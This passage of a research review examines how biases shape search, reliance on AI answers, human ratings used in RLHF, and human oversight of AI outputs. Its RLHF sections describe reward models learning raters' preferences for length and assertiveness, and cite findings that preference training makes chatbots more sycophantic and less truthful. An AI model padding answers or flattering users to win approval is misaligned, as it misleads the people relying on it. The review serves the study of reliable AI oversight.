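A warning can also be about the ranking instead of the reader. Cau and Tintarev cite a 2017 experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which alerts about biased rankings reduced the rankings' influence on opinions. People who saw the alerts clicked more, searched for longer and looked further down the list. But in the 2015 election study, participants who noticed the bias without an alert were swayed more than the rest. Alerts may work better because people see them while still deciding what to read.

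### Prompting people to think again

People who notice that their first results are one-sided might correct the problem by searching again. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people search for caffeine's health effects using their own queries, and asked half of them to search a second time. The correlation between prior and final beliefs was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one. The difference could be chance, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the second search, but the results don't show that searching more is enough.

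A different prompt, which asked people how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite query, worked better. The researchers had 431 people search for either caffeine's benefits or its risks. Half answered the question before searching, and the others only after rating their beliefs.

| When people considered the opposite query | Belief after searching for benefits | Belief after searching for risks | Gap |
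|---|---|---|---|
| After rating their beliefs | 5.16 | 3.49 | 1.67 |
| Before searching | 4.76 | 3.89 | 0.87 |

The prompt cut the gap by nearly half. This is better evidence of reduced error than the results for broader lists, because the researchers assigned the queries at random. People who fully allowed for the effect of their query should have ended up with similar beliefs, apart from some differences due to the particular facts they read. However, the prompt may also have revealed what the researchers were looking for, and answering such a question before every search would be tedious.

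Search engines could build a similar prompt into their query suggestions. *From Potential to Practice* (Rieger, Bredius and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of query priming, in which suggested queries encourage critical thinking. People in the study searched more diligently and explored more. But the second-search experiment shows that more searching doesn't necessarily weaken the influence of prior beliefs, so it would be useful to know whether the suggestions also made people more accurate.

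Rieger, Bredius and their colleagues tried to increase intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. Participants read a short text about its benefits, filled in a questionnaire about their own humility, or did both. In a preliminary study, these exercises raised people's ratings of their own humility. The text alone raised them by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale, while a control group's ratings hardly changed. But in a search experiment with 299 people who held firm opinions, the exercises had no detectable effect on which results they chose or how diligently they searched.

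The researchers suggest that the familiar search page brought back old habits, which fits Gigerenzer's finding that people keep using a habitual shortcut after their environment changes. People may also have rated themselves as humbler only because they had just read that humility is good.

### Training people to check sources

Longer training may have more effect than a short exercise. University of Queensland (2025) reports research in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which training students on a range of biases was the most helpful approach. However, this research concerned decision-making in general, and the humility experiment gives reason to doubt that such lessons automatically carry over to a search page.

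Bink and colleagues tried to solve this problem by teaching people while they searched. Their coaching chatbot encouraged lateral reading (leaving a page to see what other sites say about it) and click restraint (looking over the whole list of results before choosing one). It did not answer the medical question itself. Of the 92 people who had access to it, 89 used it, for an average of about three minutes.

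| Interface | Opened at least one result | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 85% | 66% |
| Links and a wrong AI overview | 64% | 43% |
| Links, the wrong overview and the coach | 42% | 52% |

The coached group was nine points more accurate than the group with only the overview, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 14 points less accurate than the group with only links. Bink and colleagues say these two groups' accuracy matched, but the difference was non-significant only because the researchers had set a strict threshold (P = 0.043, against a required 0.0125).

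Participants seem to have talked about how to check sources instead of checking them. Nearly everyone talked to the coach before searching, and one participant complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Others said it had made them think. Such teaching is mainly meant to get people to check sources more carefully next time, but the experiment couldn't test this because it gave each person only one question.

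### Is it manipulation to steer readers?

Most of these methods are nudges, changes that guide people's choices without removing any options. Rieger and colleagues summarise the objections of critics, who call nudges paternalistic and say they can undermine people's autonomy and stop them from learning to choose well for themselves. These objections are strongest when people don't know anything has changed, as in Leung and Urminsky's study, where participants thought they were seeing results for their own queries. Ludolph and colleagues criticise the engine that mixed in opposite results because it "outwitted" its users instead of countering their bias openly.

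Defenders of these changes reply that every ranking steers people, because a search engine has to put something first. Leung and Urminsky argue that ranking by relevance already pushes people towards narrow results. This is a good answer to the claim that leaving the results alone is neutral. But it doesn't justify every kind of steering, since a company could use the same argument to defend a ranking that favoured its preferred candidate.

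It matters whether people can see the change and easily reverse it. A visible label meets both conditions. Hiding results behind a button also meets them in principle, but more than half of the people in Rieger's second experiment never pressed the button. A search engine could broaden results openly, for instance by showing a note that pages on caffeine's risks have been added, with an option to remove them. Leung and Urminsky didn't test whether broadening would still work if users knew about it.

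Another problem with labelling results that agree with the reader is that it requires information about the reader's opinions. Rieger's participants stated their opinions beforehand, but a real search engine would have to infer them from past behaviour, which is intrusive and sometimes wrong. Even when the inference is correct, the label doesn't show whether a page is accurate, so someone who rightly believes that vaccines are safe would get warnings on the most reliable pages. Broadening doesn't require information about the reader, and neither does ranking pages by the quality of their evidence.

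When a medical question has a settled answer, a search company can justify steering people towards it by citing the evidence. People disagree about school uniforms partly because they hold different values, so the company can't justify steering them in the same way. A visible label or a "Search Broadly" button would be easier to justify on such topics because it leaves the decision to the reader.

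## What helps people notice a wrong AI answer?

Someone who sees a label on a search result can still look at the other results, but someone who reads a single AI answer mostly has to decide whether to accept it. People should accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A change that reduces overreliance (accepting wrong answers) can easily increase underreliance (rejecting right ones).

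Suppose people answering yes-or-no questions accept 90% of an AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and a warning that AI makes mistakes lowers these figures to 80% and 60%. The table uses invented numbers to show what would happen over 100 questions.

| AI answers that are right | Warning | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Person's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
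| 50 | No | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| 50 | Yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 90 | No | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| 90 | Yes | 72 | 4 | 76 |

The warning doubles the number of mistakes people catch with both the poor AI and the good one. It makes people more accurate with the poor AI and less accurate with the good one, and it would not change their accuracy with an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. In most experiments on such aids, half the AI's answers were wrong, which favours aids that make people more suspicious.

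### Words that express doubt

Confident wording raised trust in Steyvers's experiments, and it can greatly increase how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 judgements.

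*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested whether expressions of doubt help people catch mistakes. The 404 American participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search for information freely. Most also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For two groups, the researchers added doubt to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but…").

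| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain AI answers | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Doubt in the first person | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |

The first-person group caught more mistakes without rejecting more right answers. This is surprising because the researchers had added the doubt at random, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The doubt may have helped by prompting people to check other sources. The group searched the web for 34% of the answers with added doubt and 23% of the others. They were also less willing to use the system in future than people who saw plain answers (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3).

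Impersonal doubt had a clearer downside. Within that group, adding doubt to an answer raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. These comparisons were exploratory and used only four questions of each kind.

An AI's doubt would be more useful if the AI were more likely to express it when wrong, but even then readers shouldn't reject every doubtful answer. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and expresses doubt about six of its ten wrong answers and nine of its right ones. Of the 15 doubtful answers, 60% are right, but someone who checked only those 15 could find six of the ten mistakes.

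### Confidence labels and highlighting

A chatbot can also show its confidence outside the text of its answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Depending on their group, they also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing extra.

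In one experiment, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. Those who saw a confidence marking rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The marking affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to accuracy. The experiment can't show whether an accurate marking would help, and it measured ratings rather than decisions.

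Readers may also misunderstand confidence labels. In interviews with eight people, Warren and colleagues found that some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right, while others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate or came from the cited source. A confidence label could increase overreliance for one participant, who assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to.

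Highlighting can show readers which part of an answer needs checking. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared it with two other changes to advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing the advice. One group saw low-probability words highlighted in red or pink, another saw a standard reminder to verify the advice, and a third saw the reasoning without the final answer. A control group saw ordinary advice.

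The researchers measured appropriate reliance with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the reasoning questions, only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. Highlighting and leaving out the final answer led people to reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more good advice. None of the changes improved the ratio on the jar task or significantly affected accuracy on either task.

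A better ratio doesn't guarantee more correct answers, either. The invented warning above raises the ratio from 1.13 to 1.33, but people using the better AI get seven fewer questions right.

The highlighting may have failed partly because it showed how predictable each word was rather than whether the statement was true. A word can be hard to predict just because a synonym would fit equally well, and a popular myth can be made up of very predictable words. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that appears on every answer.

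### Links to sources

A link lets the reader check whether an answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called "Theta" answered half of them wrongly. The researchers had prepared its answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2024, and varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three links or both.

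| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Links made people more accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. But people with links still got most questions wrong when the AI was wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people answer wrongly without help.

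Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked in all four tasks that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links and didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect how careful they were.

Skipping the links may have been a reasonable choice. Across all the answers with links, people who clicked were about 11 percentage points more accurate and spent an extra minute on each question. Even if the links caused the whole difference, each additional right answer took more than nine extra minutes of reading. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation, and describes situations in which explanations reduce overreliance. On this view, designers should make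 checking easier. Warren's interviewees preferred extracts from the source to bare links because extracts took less effort to check.

The links in Kim's experiment led to real, relevant, mostly accurate pages, so they often exposed a wrong answer. Worse links could mislead readers who trust them without opening them. When the AI was wrong, links also made people more confident in their own answers (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for people who saw the AI's answer alone).

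### Contradictions and opposing arguments

A contradiction in an AI's answer may help people notice that it is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when they saw one of these three, and 16.7% of the time when the wrong explanation was consistent. With only three such questions, the difference could be due to the questions' topics. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often one would lead people to reject a right answer.

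Contradictions between answers can also reveal guessing. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One was trying to find out whether Tesla introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and then to 2006, so the participant kept asking and eventually got the right answer. But when people repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, they changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. A tool could show several answers to the same question side by side, though this wouldn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

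A chatbot can also give arguments both for and against a claim. Si and colleagues found that this reduced overreliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than reading the Wikipedia passages did. The two arguments may sound equally convincing, leaving readers no good reason to choose either.

### When the system declines to answer

A system that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong can protect people who never check its answers. Suppose an AI would get 80 of 100 questions right, but declines 15 of those it would get wrong and 5 of those it would get right. It now answers 80 questions, 75 of them correctly. Someone who accepts every answer would be right on 94% of the answered questions, instead of 80% if the AI answered all 100, but would have no answer to the other 20.

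However, people dislike it when an AI refuses to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with responses based on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system declined none, two or four of the questions, and half of the answers it gave were deliberately wrong. People rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, but found them more satisfying than refusals. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when the system declined two questions, but made no clear difference when it declined four.

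The refusals did not make people trust the remaining answers more. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't take refusals as a sign that a system is being selective. But the system in this study wasn't selective, because the researchers rotated the refusals across questions, and half of the remaining answers were wrong however often it declined. Participants would have been mistaken to trust those answers more, so the result may not apply to a system that declines the questions it is likely to get wrong.

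Refusals had little effect on people's overall opinion of the system, except among those with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the one that never refused. These people were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

People who have already worked out an answer can notice when the AI disagrees with them. Designers can encourage users to think first by making them commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. Researchers call these features cognitive forcing functions.

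In 2021, researchers compared these three designs with one that immediately showed the suggestion and an explanation. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. When it did, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who had to think first and 49% for people with no AI.

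Across all the questions, however, the first two groups did about equally well (56% and 57%). These figures imply that when the AI was right, people who had to think first were right about 67% of the time, and those who saw its suggestion immediately about 72%. Thinking first seems to have lost people about as many right answers as it gained them, although the averages are too rough to establish the five-point drop.

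People who had to think first also found the system more complex, and one version made them wait 30 seconds for every suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In those cases, thinking first helped people who enjoy mental effort choose the best replacement, but had no clear effect on that choice among people who don't.

Whether users should change their minds when an AI disagrees with them depends on how much they know. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. If the user is right 60% of the time, the AI will be right in 86% of their disagreements, so the user should usually accept its answer. If the user is an expert who is right 95% of the time, the AI will be right in only 32% of them. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is therefore most useful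 for people who already know the subject, and others may become anchored to a bad first guess.

All of Bo's participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, but they still relied on it poorly. Their accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 36% to 46%, but it could have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. People also took significantly longer to process the version of the advice that left out the final answer.

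Bink and colleagues tested their coaching chatbot on people aged 18 to 82. It asked questions instead of giving an answer, and it relied on what people told it because it couldn't see their searches or results. Many participants described sensible ways to check a source, though one thought a secure web address made a site trustworthy.

The coach made no clear difference to accuracy, and it did not significantly change people's confidence or how many searches they made. Bink and colleagues report no significant effect on the number of pages people opened, but their averages leave out everyone who opened none. If we include those people, the average was 1.7 pages with links alone, 1.2 with the wrong AI overview and 0.7 with the overview and the coach.

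### Do these aids work when most answers are right?

The table gives rough estimates of how each aid would perform with a more accurate AI, based on the experiments that reported results separately for right and wrong answers. The estimates assume that people would treat each kind of answer as they did in those experiments.

| Task and aid | Correct if half the AI's answers are wrong | Correct if a tenth are wrong |
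|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, no AI | 71% | 77% |
| Medical questions, plain AI answers | 61% | 83% |
| Medical questions, doubt in the first person | 69% | 86% |
| Factual questions, answer only | 45% | 63% |
| Factual questions, explanation | 48% | 72% |
| Factual questions, links | 53% | 69% |
| Factual questions, explanation and links | 52% | 74% |
| Meals, suggestion shown at once | 40% | 66% |
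| Meals, thinking first | 47% | 63% |

Some of the rankings would change if only a tenth of the AI's answers were wrong. People answering medical questions did best without AI in the original experiment, but in this case they would do better with it. People without AI would also score higher than before, because the questions the AI got right were easier. Explanations would become more valuable than links, and thinking first would go from a clear advantage to a slight disadvantage. First-person doubt and links would still help. I would choose links with an explanation for most everyday questions, since they don't depend on the model detecting its own errors.

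The evidence on expressions of doubt, links and contradictions comes only from experiments in which half the answers were wrong. Half were also wrong in the tests of highlighting on reasoning questions, as were half of the answers given in the tests of refusals. Bink's overview was wrong whenever someone asked it the medical question directly. The most realistic tests were those of thinking first, where 25% of suggestions were wrong, and of opposing arguments, where ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of claims that people had written to be difficult. Many everyday answers from current models are probably more reliable than that.

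Including so many mistakes lets researchers collect enough judgments of wrong answers without asking each participant to judge a large number of answers. Kim's 308 participants judged eight answers each, including 1,232 wrong answers in total. If only 2% of the answers had been wrong, each participant would have had to judge 200 answers for the study to include as many wrong ones.

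## Do the biases of human raters pass into the systems they train?

Search companies and AI developers pay people to judge web pages and answers, then use those judgements to build their systems. These raters are prone to the same biases as anyone else who looks something up. The companies pool thousands of judgements, which removes some of the errors but leaves others for the system to learn.

### From ratings to a search engine or a chatbot

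To improve a search engine, a company shows paid assessors a query and a document and asks how relevant the document is. At Microsoft's Bing, assessors chose from five labels running from "bad" to "perfect" (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022, *The Crowd is Made of People*). A learning algorithm looks for features that predict good labels, such as words that match the query, and uses them to rank new pages. The company also uses labels to compare versions of the engine, so a bias in the labels can affect both what the engine learns and whether anyone notices the bias.

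Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters score them or pick the best. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much raters would like an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

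A common type of reward model gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer answer about 0.41 higher, and the language model can then earn extra reward by padding. In theory, full training has this effect:

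odds of writing the long version afterwards = odds before × (odds that raters prefer it)^(1 ÷ penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.5 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58. A model that wrote the two versions equally often before training would then write the longer one 98% of the time. Real training doesn't fully reach this theoretical result, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in a chatbot.

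### What biased labels do to a ranking

For *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) paid online workers three cents a label to judge whether documents were relevant to a topic. Experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already labelled the same documents, so Eickhoff could check the workers' accuracy. He compared a plain page, showing only the document's title and text, with four pages designed to provoke a bias. Small tests measured each effect separately, and a larger test used 4,500 topic-document pairs.

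| Page | Result in a small test | Accuracy in the larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | About 80% accuracy | 79% |
| Anchoring: workers guessed from the document's age, length and a meaningless "k-Index", then saw the text | 67% accuracy, against 81% when everything appeared at once | 63% |
| Bandwagon: the page gave earlier workers' votes | 76% accuracy, against 80% without the votes | 69% |
| Missing information: the page listed some unimportant details as "unknown" | Workers called 44% of documents relevant, against 59% with the details filled in | 70% |
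| Decoy: an irrelevant document appeared beside a similar but worse one | Workers ranked it most relevant 35% of the time, against 12% with an unrelated document | 71% |

The anchoring is clearly an error. The first guess was worthless (49% accurate), like the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, so it should have had no influence once workers could read the document. The 67% is what we would expect if workers kept their first guess about 44% of the time regardless of the text.

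Eickhoff then trained ranking systems on the labels and scored them with nDCG, a measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant documents come first. The table gives the results for one standard learning algorithm and an older keyword formula that needs no training.

| Documents | Expert labels | Plain-page labels | Anchored labels | Keyword formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
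| Medical papers | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| News | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A system trained on anchored labels did worse than an untrained one. Biased labels also distorted comparisons between systems. Eickhoff used both kinds of labels to rank systems that research teams had entered in past competitions. The rankings based on plain-page labels had correlations of 0.74 to 0.93 with the experts' rankings, while those based on anchored labels had correlations of 0.53 to 0.72.

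These systems lost quality, but they probably didn't learn to anchor. The workers' first guesses had almost nothing to do with the documents, so they mostly added noise that made real patterns harder to find. A system can only copy a bias that follows something it can detect, such as the name of a website. In *Domain bias in web search*, Ieong, Mishra and colleagues found that people tend to believe a page is more relevant just because it comes from a particular site. Azzopardi lists Wikipedia among the sites that assessors favour. Some of this trust is sensible because a known site has a track record, but a search engine trained on such labels could rank a mediocre page from a famous site above a better one from an unknown site.

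### Biases among professional assessors

Eickhoff designed the pages to bias raters, whereas Thomas and colleagues looked for similar effects in Bing's ordinary work. Bing's assessors had studied long guidelines and passed a test, and they were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Auditors also checked their labels. Scores still varied with the time of day by about 6.5 points on a 0–100 scale, and were lowest in the small hours. Two versions of the engine usually differ by a few points at most, so a company that had one labelled at night and the other at lunchtime could pick the worse one.

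The assessors also gave higher scores to sites they had seen before, by about half a point per encounter. When their first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". This tendency to repeat the first label faded to chance after about ten documents, as anchoring would predict. Generous assessors could explain some of the repetition but not the fading, because they would give high labels all day.

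Earlier documents can push labels in either direction. In a 2013 experiment by Scholer and colleagues, which Thomas and colleagues describe, people who began with twenty poor documents scored later ones about 0.3 points higher on a four-point scale than people who began with good ones. Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, studied the effect of the immediately preceding document. They had 220 assessors label documents for 400 queries, some with another document first and some without. After a "good" or "perfect" document, assessors tended to repeat the label, but after a "bad" one they were less likely to say "bad".

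Shokouhi and colleagues think both findings can be right. A long run of poor documents lowers an assessor's standards, while a single document only leads the assessor to expect the next one to be similar. Lower standards do little harm if the search engine only has to rank pages for one query, but they make labels from different queries hard to compare.

### Seeing how others voted

In Eickhoff's bandwagon test, true information about earlier votes made workers less accurate, because some followed early mistakes. But according to Azzopardi, Harris's *Detecting cognitive bias in a relevance assessment task using an eye tracker* (2019) found that true information about other assessors' decisions made people more accurate and more confident.

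Following the majority can be a good rule. If five earlier workers each have an 80% chance of being right and decide independently, their majority will be right 94% of the time, so an equally accurate sixth worker should usually go along with them. But if each worker copies the one before, five matching votes are no more reliable than one. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a disagreement among researchers, some of whom expect information about others' answers to improve accuracy while others fear herding.

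The company's interests also differ from the individual worker's. Azzopardi points out that someone paid per label gains by copying a majority that is usually right. The company, however, is paying for new information. It could get both that information and the benefit of the majority's accuracy by collecting each worker's own label before revealing the others.

### What raters reward in an answer

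Checking facts takes more effort than noticing a confident tone. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models, including Llama 2 13B and Cohere's Command, write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. One group of online workers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers carefully marked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

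The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because better answers may also sound more assertive, but that can't explain the missed errors. The researchers knew their own hypothesis when they marked the examples, so their error counts aren't a perfect standard either.

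Workers' general impressions also affected their judgement of facts. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with answers to other prompts. Workers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals to answer.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the largest recent analysis of answer length. It covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person rated up to four answers to the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the differences between those ratings.

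| Feature of the answer | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Refusals or disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest link with ratings of all the features, but ratings within a conversation typically ranged over 52 points, so length alone decided few comparisons. People also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. They may often have been right that longer answers were more informative, because half the answers had 57 words or fewer and a longer one could easily say more. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, so they can't tell whether people were fairly rewarding detail or were biased towards padding.

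The preference for longer answers isn't universal. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that neither human nor AI ratings rose with length. But Chen and colleagues cite work showing that reward models, which are trained to imitate human preferences, favour longer answers. This suggests that the models learn the preference from human raters.

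People may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them, as Cheng's participants did. Chen and colleagues cite research by Mrinank Sharma and others (a different Sharma from the one who compared chatbots with search pages) as showing that people prefer responses that agree with them. Training on approval can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. Hosking and colleagues cite the 2023 version of Mrinank Sharma's research as finding that training for human preferences can make answers more sycophantic and less truthful.

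Evidence that this happened to a particular chatbot is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Command at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked for Cohere, which makes Command.

### Why more raters don't always help

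Suppose answer B is one point better than answer A, and each rater's judgement of the gap is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of five points. A single rater will prefer B only 58% of the time. Averaging the judgements of 100 independent raters reduces the standard deviation to half a point, so B comes out ahead 98% of the time.

Now suppose A sounds more confident, and this raises every rater's score for it by two points. The typical rater now sees A as one point better than B. A single rater will prefer A 58% of the time, and the average of 100 raters will favour A 98% of the time. Adding raters reduces the random errors but not the shared one, so the company is almost certain to choose the worse answer.

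Eickhoff's results show the limits of pooling labels. The four biased sets of labels were between 63% and 71% accurate. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority vote would have been right about 76% of the time, but it was right only 69%. Many of the errors must have been on the same documents, either because those documents were hard or because different biases led to the same mistake. Shokouhi and colleagues also took a majority vote of three assessors for each label, and the previous document still influenced the labels.

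Pooling ratings can also hide real differences in taste. If most raters like detail and a minority want brevity, a single reward model will mostly reflect the majority's preference. The minority will then get longer answers than they want, even though the raters made no error.

### Training raters and changing their task

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated raters and combining their judgements carefully. Training probably helps. In one Bing test, 32% of untrained workers preferred a results page with a glaring green background when it was on the left, and 21% did when it was on the right. Experienced assessors favoured the left by only about 2%, though they were comparing different pages. Bing's trained assessors also still showed anchoring and scored differently at night.

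Changing the task can remove a bias that remains after training. If half the workers see the green page on the left and the other half see it on the right, the advantage of the left side cancels out. Thomas and colleagues recommend this, along with mixing queries within a session and labelling competing systems at the same time. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* lists twelve points for finding such problems in a task's design.

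Companies also mix in questions with known answers and block workers who get too many wrong. These questions catch careless workers, but they will catch a bias only if some are designed to trigger it, for example by showing a confident answer that contains a clear mistake. Thomas and colleagues say that Bing's platform can also block workers who disagree too often with their peers. That could backfire when raters share a bias, because the one rater who notices the mistake would look unreliable.

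Developers can avoid passing on raters' biases when a program can check the model's answers, for example by running code against tests or comparing the solution of an equation with the correct one. They can then reward the model for being right, and a confident tone doesn't increase the reward. But the tests may miss some faults, and no such program can determine whether advice to a grieving friend is good.

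### Biases in AI judges

Developers also use AI judges, language models that rate answers or documents in place of people. They are cheap and don't get tired, but they have biases of their own. *Peering Through Preferences* describes a test in which researchers added a reworded copy of a list to the answer that contained it. The AI judges preferred the longer version, although it contained nothing new. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) examined whether the priming that Scholer found in people also affects language models that judge documents in batches. Both papers predate current models.

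Some of these biases may come from people, since language models learn from human writing and ratings. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which human and AI judges shared biases. An AI judge that gives confident answers higher scores would be a poor check on human raters who do the same.

Adding more AI judges may not help much either. A hundred copies of one model will mostly make the same mistakes, as in the example of raters swayed by tone. Kim and Torr warn that similar models debating a question can reinforce one another's errors instead of correcting them. Judges from different companies would probably share fewer errors, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

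An AI judge is at least easier to test for bias than a person. A developer can give it the same two answers in both orders, or pad one with repetition, and count how often its verdict changes. Unlike a human rater, the model can start each test with no memory of the last, so the developer can measure the bias on thousands of pairs and correct for it.

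## Can people who oversee AI answers tell when they are wrong?

Raters help build an AI system, but once it is in use, other people have to decide whether to act on its answers, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis. Human oversight means that people check the system's outputs and have the power to reject or correct them. This improves decisions only if they can tell wrong outputs from right ones.

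### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output and neglecting evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that it causes. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to.

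*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch has little reason to keep watching a machine that is usually right.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check.

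*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

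### Doctors who get wrong advice

Researchers have recently run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

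Physicians who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got the original advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of that difference came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points per case.

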